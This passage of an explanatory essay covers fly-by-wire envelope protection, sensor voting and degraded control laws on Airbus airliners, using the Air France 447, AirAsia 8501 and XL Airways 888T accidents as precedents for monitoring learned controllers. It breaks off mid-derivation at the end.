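# Aircraft envelope protection and degraded control laws as a precedent for learned controllers

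## Fly-by-wire, envelope protection and control laws

Envelope protection is software that stops a pilot's command from taking an aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, attitudes and loads within which it flies safely. Airliners have had it in full form since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. It works only while the flight computers have reliable measurements of the aircraft's motion through the air. When they lose those measurements, they switch to a simpler program with fewer protections, and the pilots must keep the aircraft within the limits that the software no longer enforces. Engineers use a similar arrangement for learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training, usually of a neural network, rather than from hand-written rules. A monitor checks the controller and its inputs, and hands control to a simpler system when they look wrong. But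 the monitor and the simpler system also need inputs, and if they share sensors with the controller, the event that calls for the handover can also corrupt the readings that should reveal it.

On older airliners, cables and pulleys run from the cockpit to hydraulic valves that move the control surfaces: elevators on the tail to pitch the nose up or down, ailerons on the wings to roll the aircraft, and a rudder to swing the nose sideways. Fly-by-wire replaces most of the cables with electrical signals and puts computers between the pilot and the surfaces. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006), a paper from inside the manufacturer, describes a closed loop in which the computers interpret the pilot's stick movement, move the surfaces to achieve the intended change of flight path, and use sensors to measure how the aircraft responds. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains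 that such computers react much faster than an alert pilot, which let the designers of Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner make its control surfaces smaller and lighter. Because the sensors are part of the loop, the flight control computers act directly on a wrong airspeed reading, whereas on a cable-controlled aircraft the error reaches the surfaces mostly through an autopilot or a pilot who acts on it.

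### Lift, stall and airspeed

The lift of a wing follows a simple formula:

L = ½ ρ V² S C(α)

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the speed of the aircraft through it, S the area of the wing, and C a coefficient that depends on α, the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the pitch angle, which is the angle between the aircraft's body and the horizon. For example, an aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose level has a pitch angle of zero but a large angle of attack. Lift increases with the angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond that, the flow over the wing breaks up and lift drops, which is a stall. Lowering the nose ends the stall by reducing the angle. A 2011 report by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, gives typical angles of attack for the Airbus A330 of 1 to 10 degrees over a whole flight and 2 to 3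 degrees in cruise.

In level flight, lift must equal weight. If the speed halves, V² falls to a quarter, so the wing must meet the air at an angle that gives four times the lift coefficient. Below some speed, no angle gives enough lift. A pilot or computer that knows the airspeed therefore knows roughly how close the wing is to stalling. The margin is small at altitude. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French air accident investigation agency BEA, gives a margin of about 1.5 degrees, or about 40 knots, between an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 (eight-tenths of the speed of sound) and the angle that sets off the stall warning.

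Too much speed is also dangerous because it loads the structure. Speed determines how strongly a control surface acts, so the 777's computers scale rudder commands by airspeed. Satellite navigation can't directly replace airspeed measurements because it gives speed over the ground. With a 100-knot tailwind, an aircraft with a ground speed of 500 knots is moving through the air at 400.

### Probes, vanes and air data units

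An airliner calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a small forward-facing tube, brings the oncoming air to rest and measures total pressure. Static ports, openings in the side of the fuselage, measure the pressure of the undisturbed air. At low speeds the difference between the two is ½ρV², so the computers can find the speed by taking a square root; at jet speeds they first derive the Mach number from both pressures. Altitude comes from static pressure, but according to the BEA, the A330 corrects its static pressure by an amount that depends on Mach number, so a wrong total pressure also shifts the altitude reading. Vanes on the forward fuselage measure the angle of attack by turning to line up with the airflow.

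An A330 has three identical air data inertial reference units, each fed by its own pitot probe, pair of static ports and vane. Each unit also has an inertial half, which tracks the aircraft's position and motion relative to the Earth by adding up measured accelerations and rotations. The ATSB notes that nearly every air data value is a fresh measurement, so a bad reading does not affect later ones, whereas an inertial error carries forward into later values.

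The flight control computers use the speeds these units supply, as do the engine controls, the autopilot, the ground proximity warning, and the system that moves the flaps and slats. The units also feed the pilots' displays. Unit 1 normally feeds the captain's display and unit 2 the first officer's, and either pilot can switch to unit 3 by hand. A separate standby instrument bypasses the units but shares its pitot probe with unit 3. The A330's displays do not show angle of attack, and the ATSB says the same is true of most aircraft types.

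### How voting works

Bartley distinguishes components that stop working, for example because they lose power, from components that keep running but deliver wrong values, such as a radio altimeter that reads 500 feet when the aircraft is 200 feet above the ground. A spare can take over from the first kind, but the second is harder to handle. The A330's units test themselves and attach an "invalid" flag to any output they find faulty, so that other systems ignore it. But a unit that is working correctly and receives a wrong pressure will compute a wrong speed, and may flag it as normal.

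Redundant units can also be checked against each other. Suppose three units read 270, 272 and 190 knots. The computers take the median, 270, because a single faulty reading barely affects it. If the faulty unit read 20 instead of 190, the median would still be 270, and if it read 600, the median would be 272. The average of the original readings would be 244, well below the two that agree. If one reading stays too far from the others, the computers can reject it and continue with two. If those two then read 270 and 190, the computers can detect the disagreement but cannot tell which reading is right. According to Bartley, the 777 discards both values when this happens with its radio altimeters.

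All this assumes that only a minority of the readings are faulty. If one event affects two probes in the same way, and the readings are 190, 193 and 272, the median is 193 and the computers reject the only correct reading. If the event affects all three equally, the readings match and the computers detect no fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several redundant parts fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each probe gives a false reading once in a thousand flight hours. If the probes fail independently, all three will be wrong in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If just one in a hundred of these failures comes from something that affects all three, they will all be wrong about once in 100,000 hours, which is ten thousand times more often. The certification rules, as Traverse and colleagues summarise them, require that any combination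 of failures with catastrophic consequences occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Airbus designs its flight control computers to avoid shared faults. Each one has a command channel and a monitoring channel that run different software, and a significant divergence between them cuts that computer off from the rest of the aircraft. The primary and secondary computers also differ in design. These measures do not protect against a wrong reading that both channels receive, and the same cloud can affect all three pitot probes on the nose at once.

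### Normal, alternate and direct law

A control law is the algorithm that turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus uses three main levels of control law. In normal law, moving the stick forward or back commands a load factor (the ratio of lift to weight, felt as g), and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. If the pilot releases the stick in level flight, the aircraft holds 1 g and keeps its path without the pilot adjusting the trim.

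SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, lists the A330's protection limits. The nose can rise at most 30 degrees above the horizon and drop at most 15 degrees below it. Full sideways stick gives at most 67 degrees of bank, and the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees when the pilot lets go. Other protections raise the nose if the aircraft flies too fast and keep the load factor within its limits. Angle-of-attack protection has priority over all of these and holds the angle below the stalling value even if the pilot keeps the stick fully back. If the engines do not give enough thrust for level flight, the aircraft descends without stalling.

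The A330 switches to alternate law after certain failures in the flight controls or the systems that supply them. Alternate law keeps load-factor control in pitch and the limit on load factor, but it loses the limits on pitch attitude and, more seriously, the angle-of-attack protection, which is replaced by a loud stall warning. In the version called alternate 1, the stick still commands a roll rate and the bank limit remains. In alternate 2, the stick moves the ailerons and spoilers directly and there is no bank limit. SKYbrary lists a fault in one air data unit as a possible cause of alternate 1 and faults in two as a cause of alternate 2. The A330 also has monitors specific to airspeed that can trigger the switch to alternate law.

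Direct law removes every protection. The surfaces move in proportion to the stick, and the pilot has to trim by hand. The aircraft enters direct law after more serious failures, such as the loss of all three inertial units or all three primary computers. Below direct law, the crew has only a mechanical back-up, the trim wheel and rudder pedals, to keep the aircraft level while they reset the computers. An automatic change to a simpler law after a fault is called a reversion.

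These levels differ considerably in how much they depend on suspect sensors. Traverse and colleagues explain that direct law takes its gains, the factors that convert stick movement into surface movement, from the position of the slats and flaps, so a false airspeed cannot affect it. Alternate law is more exposed, because alternate 1 replaces stall protection with a nose-down command at low speed that relies on indicated airspeed. The stall warning compares the vane readings with a threshold that falls as Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. When no valid Mach number is available, the BEA says, the warning uses the threshold for speeds below Mach 0.3. That threshold is too high for an aircraft cruising at Mach 0.8, so the warning will come late. The pilots, who are also part of the fallback, read their speeds from the same three units.

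### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus's limits in normal law are hard, meaning that the pilot cannot exceed them with any stick movement. Boeing made the 777's limits soft. For example, as the pilot rolls towards the bank limit, a motor pushes back on the control wheel with increasing force, but the pilot can exceed the limit by pushing harder. Bartley calls the Boeing approach envelope "protection" and the Airbus one envelope "limiting", the reverse of what a reader of Airbus documents would expect.

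Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, reported both sides of the argument over hard limits. Airbus holds its aircraft to 2.5 g, although the structure has a 50% safety factor and should survive about 3.8 g. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who evaluated aircraft designs for the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted pilots to have some of that reserve, because a crew about to hit a mountain would accept bending the aircraft to miss it. He proposed a button on the stick that would release an extra half g with one press and another half with a second. John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an extra half g could turn an incipient stall into a real one, and that no data existed on which to base procedures or training for such a button. He added that hard limits let an ordinary pilot reach the aircraft's maximum performance quickly. With the stick fully back, an Airbus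 goes to its best angle of attack, retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust, and so loses less height than it would if the pilot flew it without this help.

Lauber's argument is stronger for the case they were discussing, where a pilot with no test-flying experience must pull up hard and the computers have accurate data on the aircraft's state. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance, and Rogers cited Airbus's special control law for extreme attitudes as a sign that the company expected some unforeseen ones. But both men were arguing about a limit that is in the right place. If the angle-of-attack reading is false, a hard limit will hold the aircraft to the wrong angle, and the pilot cannot override it. A 777 pilot can override the limit, or disconnect the primary flight computers with a switch on the overhead panel. Evans wrote that an Airbus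 has no single switch of that kind.

Boeing and Airbus disagree about overrides, but their designs are much more alike when sensors fail. Both remove envelope protection when air data are lost and leave the pilot to fly. The 777 has normal, secondary and direct modes. In secondary mode, which Bartley says a total loss of air data can trigger, the computers use simplified calculations, the autopilot and envelope protection are unavailable, and the elevator and rudder are more sensitive at some speeds. In direct mode, the pilot's signals go straight to the electronics that drive the actuators, and the aircraft handles much as it does in secondary mode.

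### The same parts in a learned controller

A system built around a learned controller has the same parts as a fly-by-wire system with envelope protection. Engineers call it run-time assurance when a trusted monitor and fallback keep an untrusted controller within safe limits while it operates.

| Term | Meaning | Aircraft counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | A controller whose behaviour comes from training | Normal law, which gives the best performance while its inputs are sound |
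| Monitor | The component that decides whether the controller or its inputs are still reliable | Voting, validity flags and comparison checks |
| Fallback | The controller, procedure or person that takes over on an alarm | Alternate or direct law, and the pilots |
| Novel condition | A situation that the designers or the training data did not cover | Weather or faults beyond those for which engineers tested the probes and the laws |

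The top row is the loosest match. Engineers wrote normal law line by line in a formal specification language, simulated it, and flew it on heavily instrumented test aircraft, so they know its inputs and certified limits. A neural network's equivalent of a certified envelope is the range of conditions its training data covered, which nobody can define exactly.

Airbus can therefore use a check that is much harder to build for a network. Traverse and colleagues mention that when the inputs lie far outside the maximum certified envelope, the computers switch to a simple law that uses only the positions of the stick and the control surfaces. This check is close to ideal because it detects novel conditions and its fallback avoids the suspect inputs. However, it responds only to extreme readings, so it would miss a false reading of 270 knots, which is well inside the envelope.

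### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm. Traverse and colleagues require a flight control system both to avoid outputting erroneous signals and to remain available. A strict monitor helps with the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. If the computers rejected any airspeed reading that differed from the others by 3 knots, gusts would repeatedly trigger the monitor, while a 60-knot threshold could leave a badly wrong probe in the vote for a long time. Even rare false alarms add up across a fleet. By 2006 Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours, and a monitor with one false alarm in every 100,000 hours would have removed protections on some 400 healthy flights.

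For this reason, designers often err towards not sounding a warning. The ATSB reports that in normal law the A330's stall warning does not sound below an angle of attack of 23 degrees, to avoid false alarms, which is reasonable while the angle-of-attack protection is working. The vanes also need enough airflow to read correctly, so if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angles of attack as invalid and the stall warning cannot sound. The BEA explains this rule as a guard against spurious warnings. However, it means that a warning that seems to depend only on the vanes also depends on the pitot probes, and falsely low speed readings can silence it.

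With independent evidence, a designer can choose a threshold and accept a known rate of each error. This does not work with shared sensors, because one event can cause either error, depending on details that nobody controls. If three probes ice up by the same amount, they give matching false speeds and the monitor detects no fault. If they ice up by different amounts, the speeds disagree and the computers drop the protections on an aircraft that was flying normally, just when the pilots' own speed displays have become unreliable.

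## Air France 447: what the crew saw and did

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes. At 2 h 10 min 05 s, the flight control computers rejected their speed readings, and two copilots took over. The angle-of-attack protection was gone, so only the pilots could keep the wing below its stalling angle. In run-time assurance terms, they were the part of the fallback that had to understand what had happened.

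The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. The monitoring pilot, in the left seat, was 37 and had 4,479 hours. According to the BEA, the pilot flying took manual control at once, tried to correct a roll with sideways stick movements that went almost from stop to stop, and raised the nose from its cruise attitude of about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The monitoring pilot called out that they had lost the speeds, then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. By 2 h 10 min 49 s the nose had come down to about 6 degrees and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees.

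Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and raised the nose again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell at some 10,000 feet per minute. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2 h 14 min 28 s, killing everyone aboard. Ice had made the speed on the left display wrong for only 29 seconds. That display had been correct for about 15 seconds when the continuous warning began, and the fault that had removed the protections was nearly over before the aircraft stalled.

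### Messages shown and messages missing

A330 pilots learn to handle most failures by reading the ECAM, a central screen that lists faults in order of priority and often gives the actions to take. On this flight it listed the fault's consequences but not its cause.

| Event | What the pilots could see or hear | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnected | A red message and a distinctive warning tone | The reason |
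| The computers rejected the measured speeds | A red "SPD LIM" flag beside the speed scale | Any message about the speeds |
| The controls reverted to alternate law | "PROT LOST" and a maximum speed | A minimum speed, and a list of what protection remained |
| Automatic thrust control stopped | An amber message and a repeated chime | The thrust that level flight needed |
| The wing approached its stalling angle | A synthetic voice calling "stall", a cricket sound and a general warning light | The stall-speed marker on the speed scale |

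The monitor that triggered alternate law was designed specifically to detect blocked pitot probes. Its activation in effect identified the fault, but the designers had the system show the crew only the symptoms. Even the message "PROT LOST" was imprecise, because the load factor limit remained.

The speed line on the screen may have misled the crew. It gave a maximum of 330 knots or Mach 0.82 but no minimum, which the BEA thinks could lead a crew to see overspeed as the main danger. Pilots' theoretical training had already taught them to fear flying too fast as much as too slowly. The pilot flying reduced thrust a few seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Almost a minute into the warning, he said he had the impression of having speed, moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. These actions would have been reasonable in a dive but were wrong in a stall.

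The cockpit was also noisy. An alarm indicating that the aircraft had left its selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The monitoring pilot read out the ECAM messages in a disorganised way, found no action among them that helped, and switched the right-hand display to air data unit 3 to give his colleague a good speed reading. This is a standard response when one unit fails. But the probe feeding unit 3 was still iced, while unit 2, which had been feeding the display, was about to recover, so the switch left his colleague with a bad reading for longer.

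### Flight directors that came back by themselves

The flight director is a pair of green bars in the middle of each pilot's main display. One bar shows how far to pitch and the other how far to roll in order to follow the path the guidance computers have calculated. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is on that path. Pilots keep the bars on for most of a normal flight, and Air France's manual told crews to follow them or switch them off.

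The guidance computers need at least two air data units that they accept as valid. When fewer than two were valid on this flight, the computers disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust control and removed the flight director bars. The autopilot and thrust control would come back only if a pilot pressed a button. The bars reappeared on their own once two units had agreed again for about one second, because their buttons on the panel were still on. Alternate law stayed in force until the end of the flight. In the report's terms, the control law was latched, the autopilot was latched until a pilot reset it, and the flight directors were not latched.

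The target behind the bars changed too. The BEA did not have a recording of the bars, but it recalculated the guidance from other data:

| Time | Guidance shown on both displays |
|---|---|
| Until 2 h 10 min 08 s | Hold the cruise altitude |
| 2 h 10 min 17–21 s | Return to the cruise altitude |
| 2 h 10 min 26–36 s | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2 h 10 min 42–43 s | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
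| 2 h 10 min 47 s to 2 h 11 min 40 s | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

When the bars returned at 2 h 10 min 26 s, the computers had selected a mode that holds a vertical speed, and the target was roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. Bars that might have helped the pilot correct his error therefore guided him to continue the climb. Small text at the top of the display showed the mode change, but neither pilot called it out.

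The flight director bars only partly explain how the pilot flew the aircraft into the stall. At first they indicated a lower pitch than the aircraft had, and the pilot's inputs were consistent with them. Then they indicated a higher pitch, while the monitoring pilot was calling for a descent. During the stall warning the nose was on average slightly above the bar. The BEA considers it likely that the pilot was trying to follow the bars, perhaps believing that they still marked the cruise altitude, and that a nose-up instruction made the stall warning less believable. It also notes that bars seem more trustworthy after they disappear and return, because a pilot can reasonably assume that the computers show them only when they are valid.

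The computers check whether two units agree, but two units can agree on a wrong speed. In two of the earlier incidents the BEA studied, crews re-engaged an autopilot while two speeds matched and both were wrong. The procedure for unreliable airspeed therefore begins with switching off the flight directors. Air France had split that procedure into an emergency manoeuvre and a longer checklist. If a crew skipped the manoeuvre because the flight did not seem to be in danger, the checklist did not include a reminder to switch them off.

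### What would have happened without the pilot's inputs

The BEA used a simulation to separate the effects of the pilot's inputs from those of the weather. It fed the recorded stick and thrust inputs into a model of the A330, added a 15-knot headwind and a series of gusts, and compared the model's motion with the real aircraft's. The comparison stops at 2 h 10 min 54 s because the model is not valid outside the known flight envelope. The pilot's inputs explain most of the change in pitch and nearly all the rolling after the first gust. Without them, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

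The aircraft kept its path without valid airspeed data because alternate law retains normal law's load-factor control. A centred stick therefore still held 1 g and left the vertical speed unchanged. The computers measure load factor with accelerometers, which ice cannot reach, and the version of alternate law in force, a variant of alternate 2 called 2B, replaces some speed-dependent gains with fixed ones set for 330 knots.

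The same law made a pull on the stick costly. Close to level flight, the upward acceleration is

a = (n − 1) g

where n is the load factor. Apart from turbulence, the pilot's inputs produced up to 1.4 g. If he had held that value for eight seconds, the aircraft would have gained about 31 metres per second of vertical speed, or 6,200 feet per minute. And because a centred stick preserves whatever path the aircraft is on, letting go would not have ended the climb. He had to push, and to keep pushing until the climb stopped. He did push, several times, but never enough to bring the aircraft back to level flight.

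The aircraft lost speed as it climbed. If thrust and drag cancel, ½V² + gh stays constant, so speed falls as height increases. An A330 at Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet in a standard atmosphere has a true airspeed of about 460 knots. Climbing 3,000 feet would reduce that to about 380 knots, before any loss from the extra drag. The displayed speed, which is lower than true airspeed in thin air, fell from about 275 knots to 185.

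Doing nothing would not have been entirely safe either, because the aircraft would have slowly lost speed. The autopilot had been slowing it slightly, and the thrust control had disconnected with the engine fans at 84% of their reference speed, when level flight needed about 95%. Alternate 2 does not keep the wings level, so a pilot had to do it. A pilot who made small roll corrections, restored the thrust and left the pitch almost alone would have been close to following the unreliable airspeed procedure, which is to hold a fixed pitch attitude and thrust. The airspeed readings would have come back within about a minute.

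The pilot flying could not run that simulation, and he had reasons to act. The iced probes had also distorted the correction to static pressure, which lowered the displayed altitude by about 300 feet, and he may have been trying to climb back. For the previous half hour he had hoped to climb above the cloud, and he had little or no practice in flying by hand at that height. These reasons help to explain why he first pulled back on the stick, but they explain less well why he kept pulling. The BEA lists several hypotheses for that without choosing one, though it did rule out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty.

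In August 2012, Sébastien David, who led the investigation's human factors group, told a conference that one of the accident's main lessons concerned how pilots respond when the autopilot disconnects in cruise, not the change of control law (Rosenkrans, *Time to Reflect*, 2012). The simulation partly supports him, since the change of law barely altered how the aircraft behaved in pitch. But after the change, a hard pull could stall the aircraft, and a pilot used to angle-of-attack protection may pull harder than he would in another type. David said the investigators did not know how far the crew had understood what the change meant.

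### A stick that gives no sense of speed

On an aircraft with conventional controls, the pilot can feel the speed fall. The aircraft is trimmed for one speed. As it slows below that speed, the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull back harder to stay level. This tendency is called positive longitudinal static stability. Near the stall, the pilot is pulling with noticeable force or holding the stick far back, and so can tell that something is wrong even if every speed display has failed.

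The A330's pitch law removes this. As speed decays, the computers move the elevators and then the whole horizontal tail to keep the commanded load factor, and the pilot feels no change in the stick. On Air France 447, the tail moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The BEA notes that an A330 in this law can stall with no stick input if thrust is too low.

Certification authorities knew about this neutral stability and accepted it because the envelope protections would stop the aircraft before it stalled. The control law in force that night, alternate 2B, kept the neutral stability but lost those protections. The sidesticks also make it hard for one pilot to see what the other is doing, so the monitoring pilot had to infer from the instruments, at night and in cloud, that the other was pulling back.

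He and the captain also had the stall warning. But it had sounded only briefly, twice, at the start, and later it stopped whenever the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. After that, pushing the nose down could bring the warning back. At least twice, the pilot flying responded to the renewed warning by pulling up.

### How earlier crews had coped

Airlines had seen this fault before. The BEA examined 13 cases in which an A330 or the closely related A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The data came from Air France, TAM, Qatar Airways, Northwest and Air Caraïbes Atlantique. The autopilot disconnected in all 13 cases, and in 12 the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The stall warning sounded in nine. Every aircraft remained within its flight envelope. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents, the largest of 3,500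 feet.

None of those crews appears to have applied the unreliable airspeed procedure or the actions that pilots are supposed to know by heart. The investigators found no sign that anyone had switched off the flight directors, quickly reset the thrust or set the pitch attitude of 5 degrees. Four crews did not recognise that the speeds were unreliable. The crews survived by holding the cruise attitude or descending a little, which works well in an aircraft that holds its flight path without pilot input. These flights therefore show that the handling qualities of alternate law were forgiving, but they provide very little evidence about the procedure that crews were supposed to follow.

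Thirteen good outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If one crew in five lost control, 13 in a row would still keep control about once in 18 times (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). A fourteenth case, which the BEA left out of the main study because it had no crew report, resembled the accident. On 12 November 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled back on their sidesticks when the autopilot disconnected, one of them to the stop. The nose reached 13 degrees and the angle of attack 10. The load on the aircraft swung between 1.96 g and −0.26 g over four minutes. But the pilots pushed firmly forward each time the stall warning sounded, and the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The first reaction on Air France 447 therefore had a precedent, and its crew differed mainly in how they responded to the stall warning.

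Crew reports from 17 similar events explain some of the reluctance. Crews found the situation hard to analyse among so many alarms. Some did not use the procedure because its title used the word "unreliable" and they had no doubt that their speeds were wrong. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with everything else.

Air France had recorded nine such incidents in its safety reports between May 2008 and March 2009, and an analysis after the accident found six more that crews had not reported in that form. In the autumn of 2008 the airline concluded that the incidents posed no immediate threat to safety. Airbus told it that the memorised actions applied only when safety was at risk, and that this was not the case in cruise. No crew was using the procedure, but each incident that ended well made it look adequate.

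The crew's training had not prepared them for this. The three pilots had each practised unreliable airspeed once on an A330 simulator, in March 2008, December 2008 and February 2009. The exercise took place just after take-off, in normal law, with a recognisable pattern of false speeds, no alarms and few messages on the screen. Over the Atlantic, the false speeds formed no recognisable pattern and the screen was crowded with messages. Neither copilot had trained at high altitude, either in the unreliable airspeed procedure or in flying by hand.

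The certification analysis rated a total loss of airspeed data as "major", well below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the problem. The BEA found that this assumption had failed. It described the first response and the diagnosis as defences that could fail together, because a crew that loses control of the flight path also loses the calm and the time needed for a diagnosis. This is a common-cause failure in the pilots themselves, since the event that deprived the computers of airspeed data also produced the alarms, the false altitude and the surprise that overwhelmed the pilots when they took over.

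### Indonesia AirAsia 8501

Five years later, an A320 was lost in alternate law with its speed probes working. Indonesia AirAsia 8501 left Surabaya for Singapore on 28 December 2014, and all 162 people aboard died. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, reported in 2015 that a cracked solder joint in the unit that limits rudder movement had caused the same fault message four times during the flight. After the fourth, the recorded data matched the effect of cutting and restoring power at the circuit breakers for the two flight augmentation computers, which handle rudder functions and part of the envelope protection. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the aircraft reverted to alternate law. A small rudder deflection began to roll it to the left, unopposed, until the bank reached 54 degrees.

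The copilot then made strong nose-up inputs. The aircraft climbed from 32,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled. The captain called "pull down", which was contradictory because pulling the stick raises the nose, and the copilot kept pulling. The stall warning sounded, but the crew did not recover the aircraft.

After the autopilot disconnected, both flights had an unexpected roll, a large pull on the sidestick, a climb of thousands of feet and a stall that no one named. Because the AirAsia crew had correct airspeeds, false readings cannot be the whole explanation for Air France 447. The AirAsia accident is some evidence that a sudden handover in cruise is dangerous even when the instruments are right, although we cannot estimate a rate from two accidents among the many millions of flights by Airbus's fly-by-wire fleet.

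### Surprise, practice and the "ironies of automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which mainly concerned industrial process control. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But skills decline without use, so even an experienced operator may no longer be good at manual control after years of monitoring. The operator also has to take over when something unusual is wrong, which calls for more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge added that the operator needs time to build a picture of the state of the process, and that the most reliable systems, where people intervene least, may need the greatest investment in training.

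In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They had mostly retained their instrument scanning and aircraft control skills, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If that result carries over, pilots taking over from automation are more likely to struggle with diagnosis than with hand skills. It may not carry over fully, since the exercises did not reproduce a degraded control law near the aircraft's ceiling.

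*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman et al., 2017) reports an experiment in which twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. In the unexpected stall, they had more difficulty following the recovery procedure they had just practised. Pilots in a simulator know that something will go wrong, so the effect is probably larger in an aircraft at night. The finding is also relevant to airline training before 2009, when pilots met the stall warning in planned exercises at around 10,000 feet, with the recovery already rehearsed.

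### Who was responsible

The BEA does not assign blame. Its list of causes starts with the inconsistent speeds and the inappropriate control inputs, followed by the crew's failure to connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure, to notice the approaching stall and to diagnose it. It then lists underlying factors, including the missing high-altitude training, the lack of a clear display of the speed disagreement, the flight directors, and a reporting system that never revealed that crews were not using the procedure.

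According to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026), a manslaughter conviction in the French criminal courts required proof of negligence and proof that it caused the crash. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody had proved these caused the deaths. The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but then appealed against the acquittal.

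On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the lower court's decision and convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court faulted Airbus for underestimating how serious the probe problem was and failing to inform airline crews properly, and Air France for inadequate training and information. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. The court accepted that the pilots might have made errors but considered that they had done as much as their abilities allowed.

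The disagreement is about whether a pilot's mistake breaks the chain of causes or is part of it. Airbus stresses erratic crew behaviour, and the 13 crews who kept control support its case. A useful test, posed by the BEA's human factors group, is whether another crew in the same seats would have done the same. The earlier incidents suggest that many crews would also have left the procedure unused and disregarded the first brief stall warnings, but that few would have kept pulling back through a continuous warning. The TAM flight does show, however, that a violent first reaction was foreseeable. The appeal ruling is easier to defend if foreseeable confusion is enough to make a company responsible for what follows than if the companies must answer for each input on the stick.

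Airbus said on the day of the verdict that it would appeal, and its lawyer said the ruling had nothing to do with justice, the law or safety. AFP reported no immediate reaction from Air France. Khaleej Times reported that French lawyers expected further appeals to France's highest court, which would focus on points of law rather than events in the cockpit and could last for years.

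## Two frozen sensors outvote a good one: XL Airways 888T and Lufthansa 1829

On Air France 447, the iced pitot probes gave conflicting speeds, so the flight control computers detected the fault and dropped the protections that depended on airspeed. On two A320-family flights, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze in almost the same position. Their readings agreed, so the computers kept using them. XL Airways 888T stalled near Perpignan, in southern France, in 2008, and all seven people aboard died. Lufthansa 1829, with 109 people aboard, dived over northern Spain in 2014 while its co-pilot pulled back on the stick, but landed safely.

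### Water in the sensor housings

XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased A320 to Air New Zealand, and the lease called for a flight to check the aircraft's systems. On 27 November 2008, according to the BEA, two XL Airways pilots flew it with an Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit's observer seat. Three engineers from Air New Zealand and one from New Zealand's aviation authority sat behind them.

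Three days earlier, a rinse to remove dust from the fuselage had forced water into two of the angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation, the maintenance manual calls for adhesive tape over the gaps at the base of each sensor before washing, and warns against high-pressure water even with the tape in place. In flight, an electric current heats the vane outside the fuselage but not the inside of the sensor body. The water froze on the bearings soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, and the two vanes stopped turning.

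*Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), by two of the BEA's investigators, describes a test in which a jet of water got past the seals of a sensor. A small quantity of water was enough to block the vane once the water froze. The investigators also found that such equipment could be mounted differently in the watertightness tests used to approve it than on an aircraft. This had not contributed to the accident, but they considered it a gap in safety.

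The vanes stopped at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, normal angles for cruise, according to *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), which reprints long extracts from the BEA's final report. They sit symmetrically on either side of the fuselage, and both froze within about two minutes of steady flight, so they stopped at nearly the same angle. If one had frozen in the climb and the other in cruise, their readings would probably have differed enough for the computers to detect the difference.

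### Why the computers kept the wrong pair

According to BFU (2015), the interim report of Germany's accident investigators on the Lufthansa flight, the A321's computers average the three angles and reject any air data unit whose angle differs from the mean by more than a threshold. As long as they accept units 1 and 2, they use only those two in later calculations, and unit 3 serves as a comparison.

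This method removes the working sensor first. Suppose both frozen vanes read *a* and the working vane reads *b*:

mean = (2a + b) / 3

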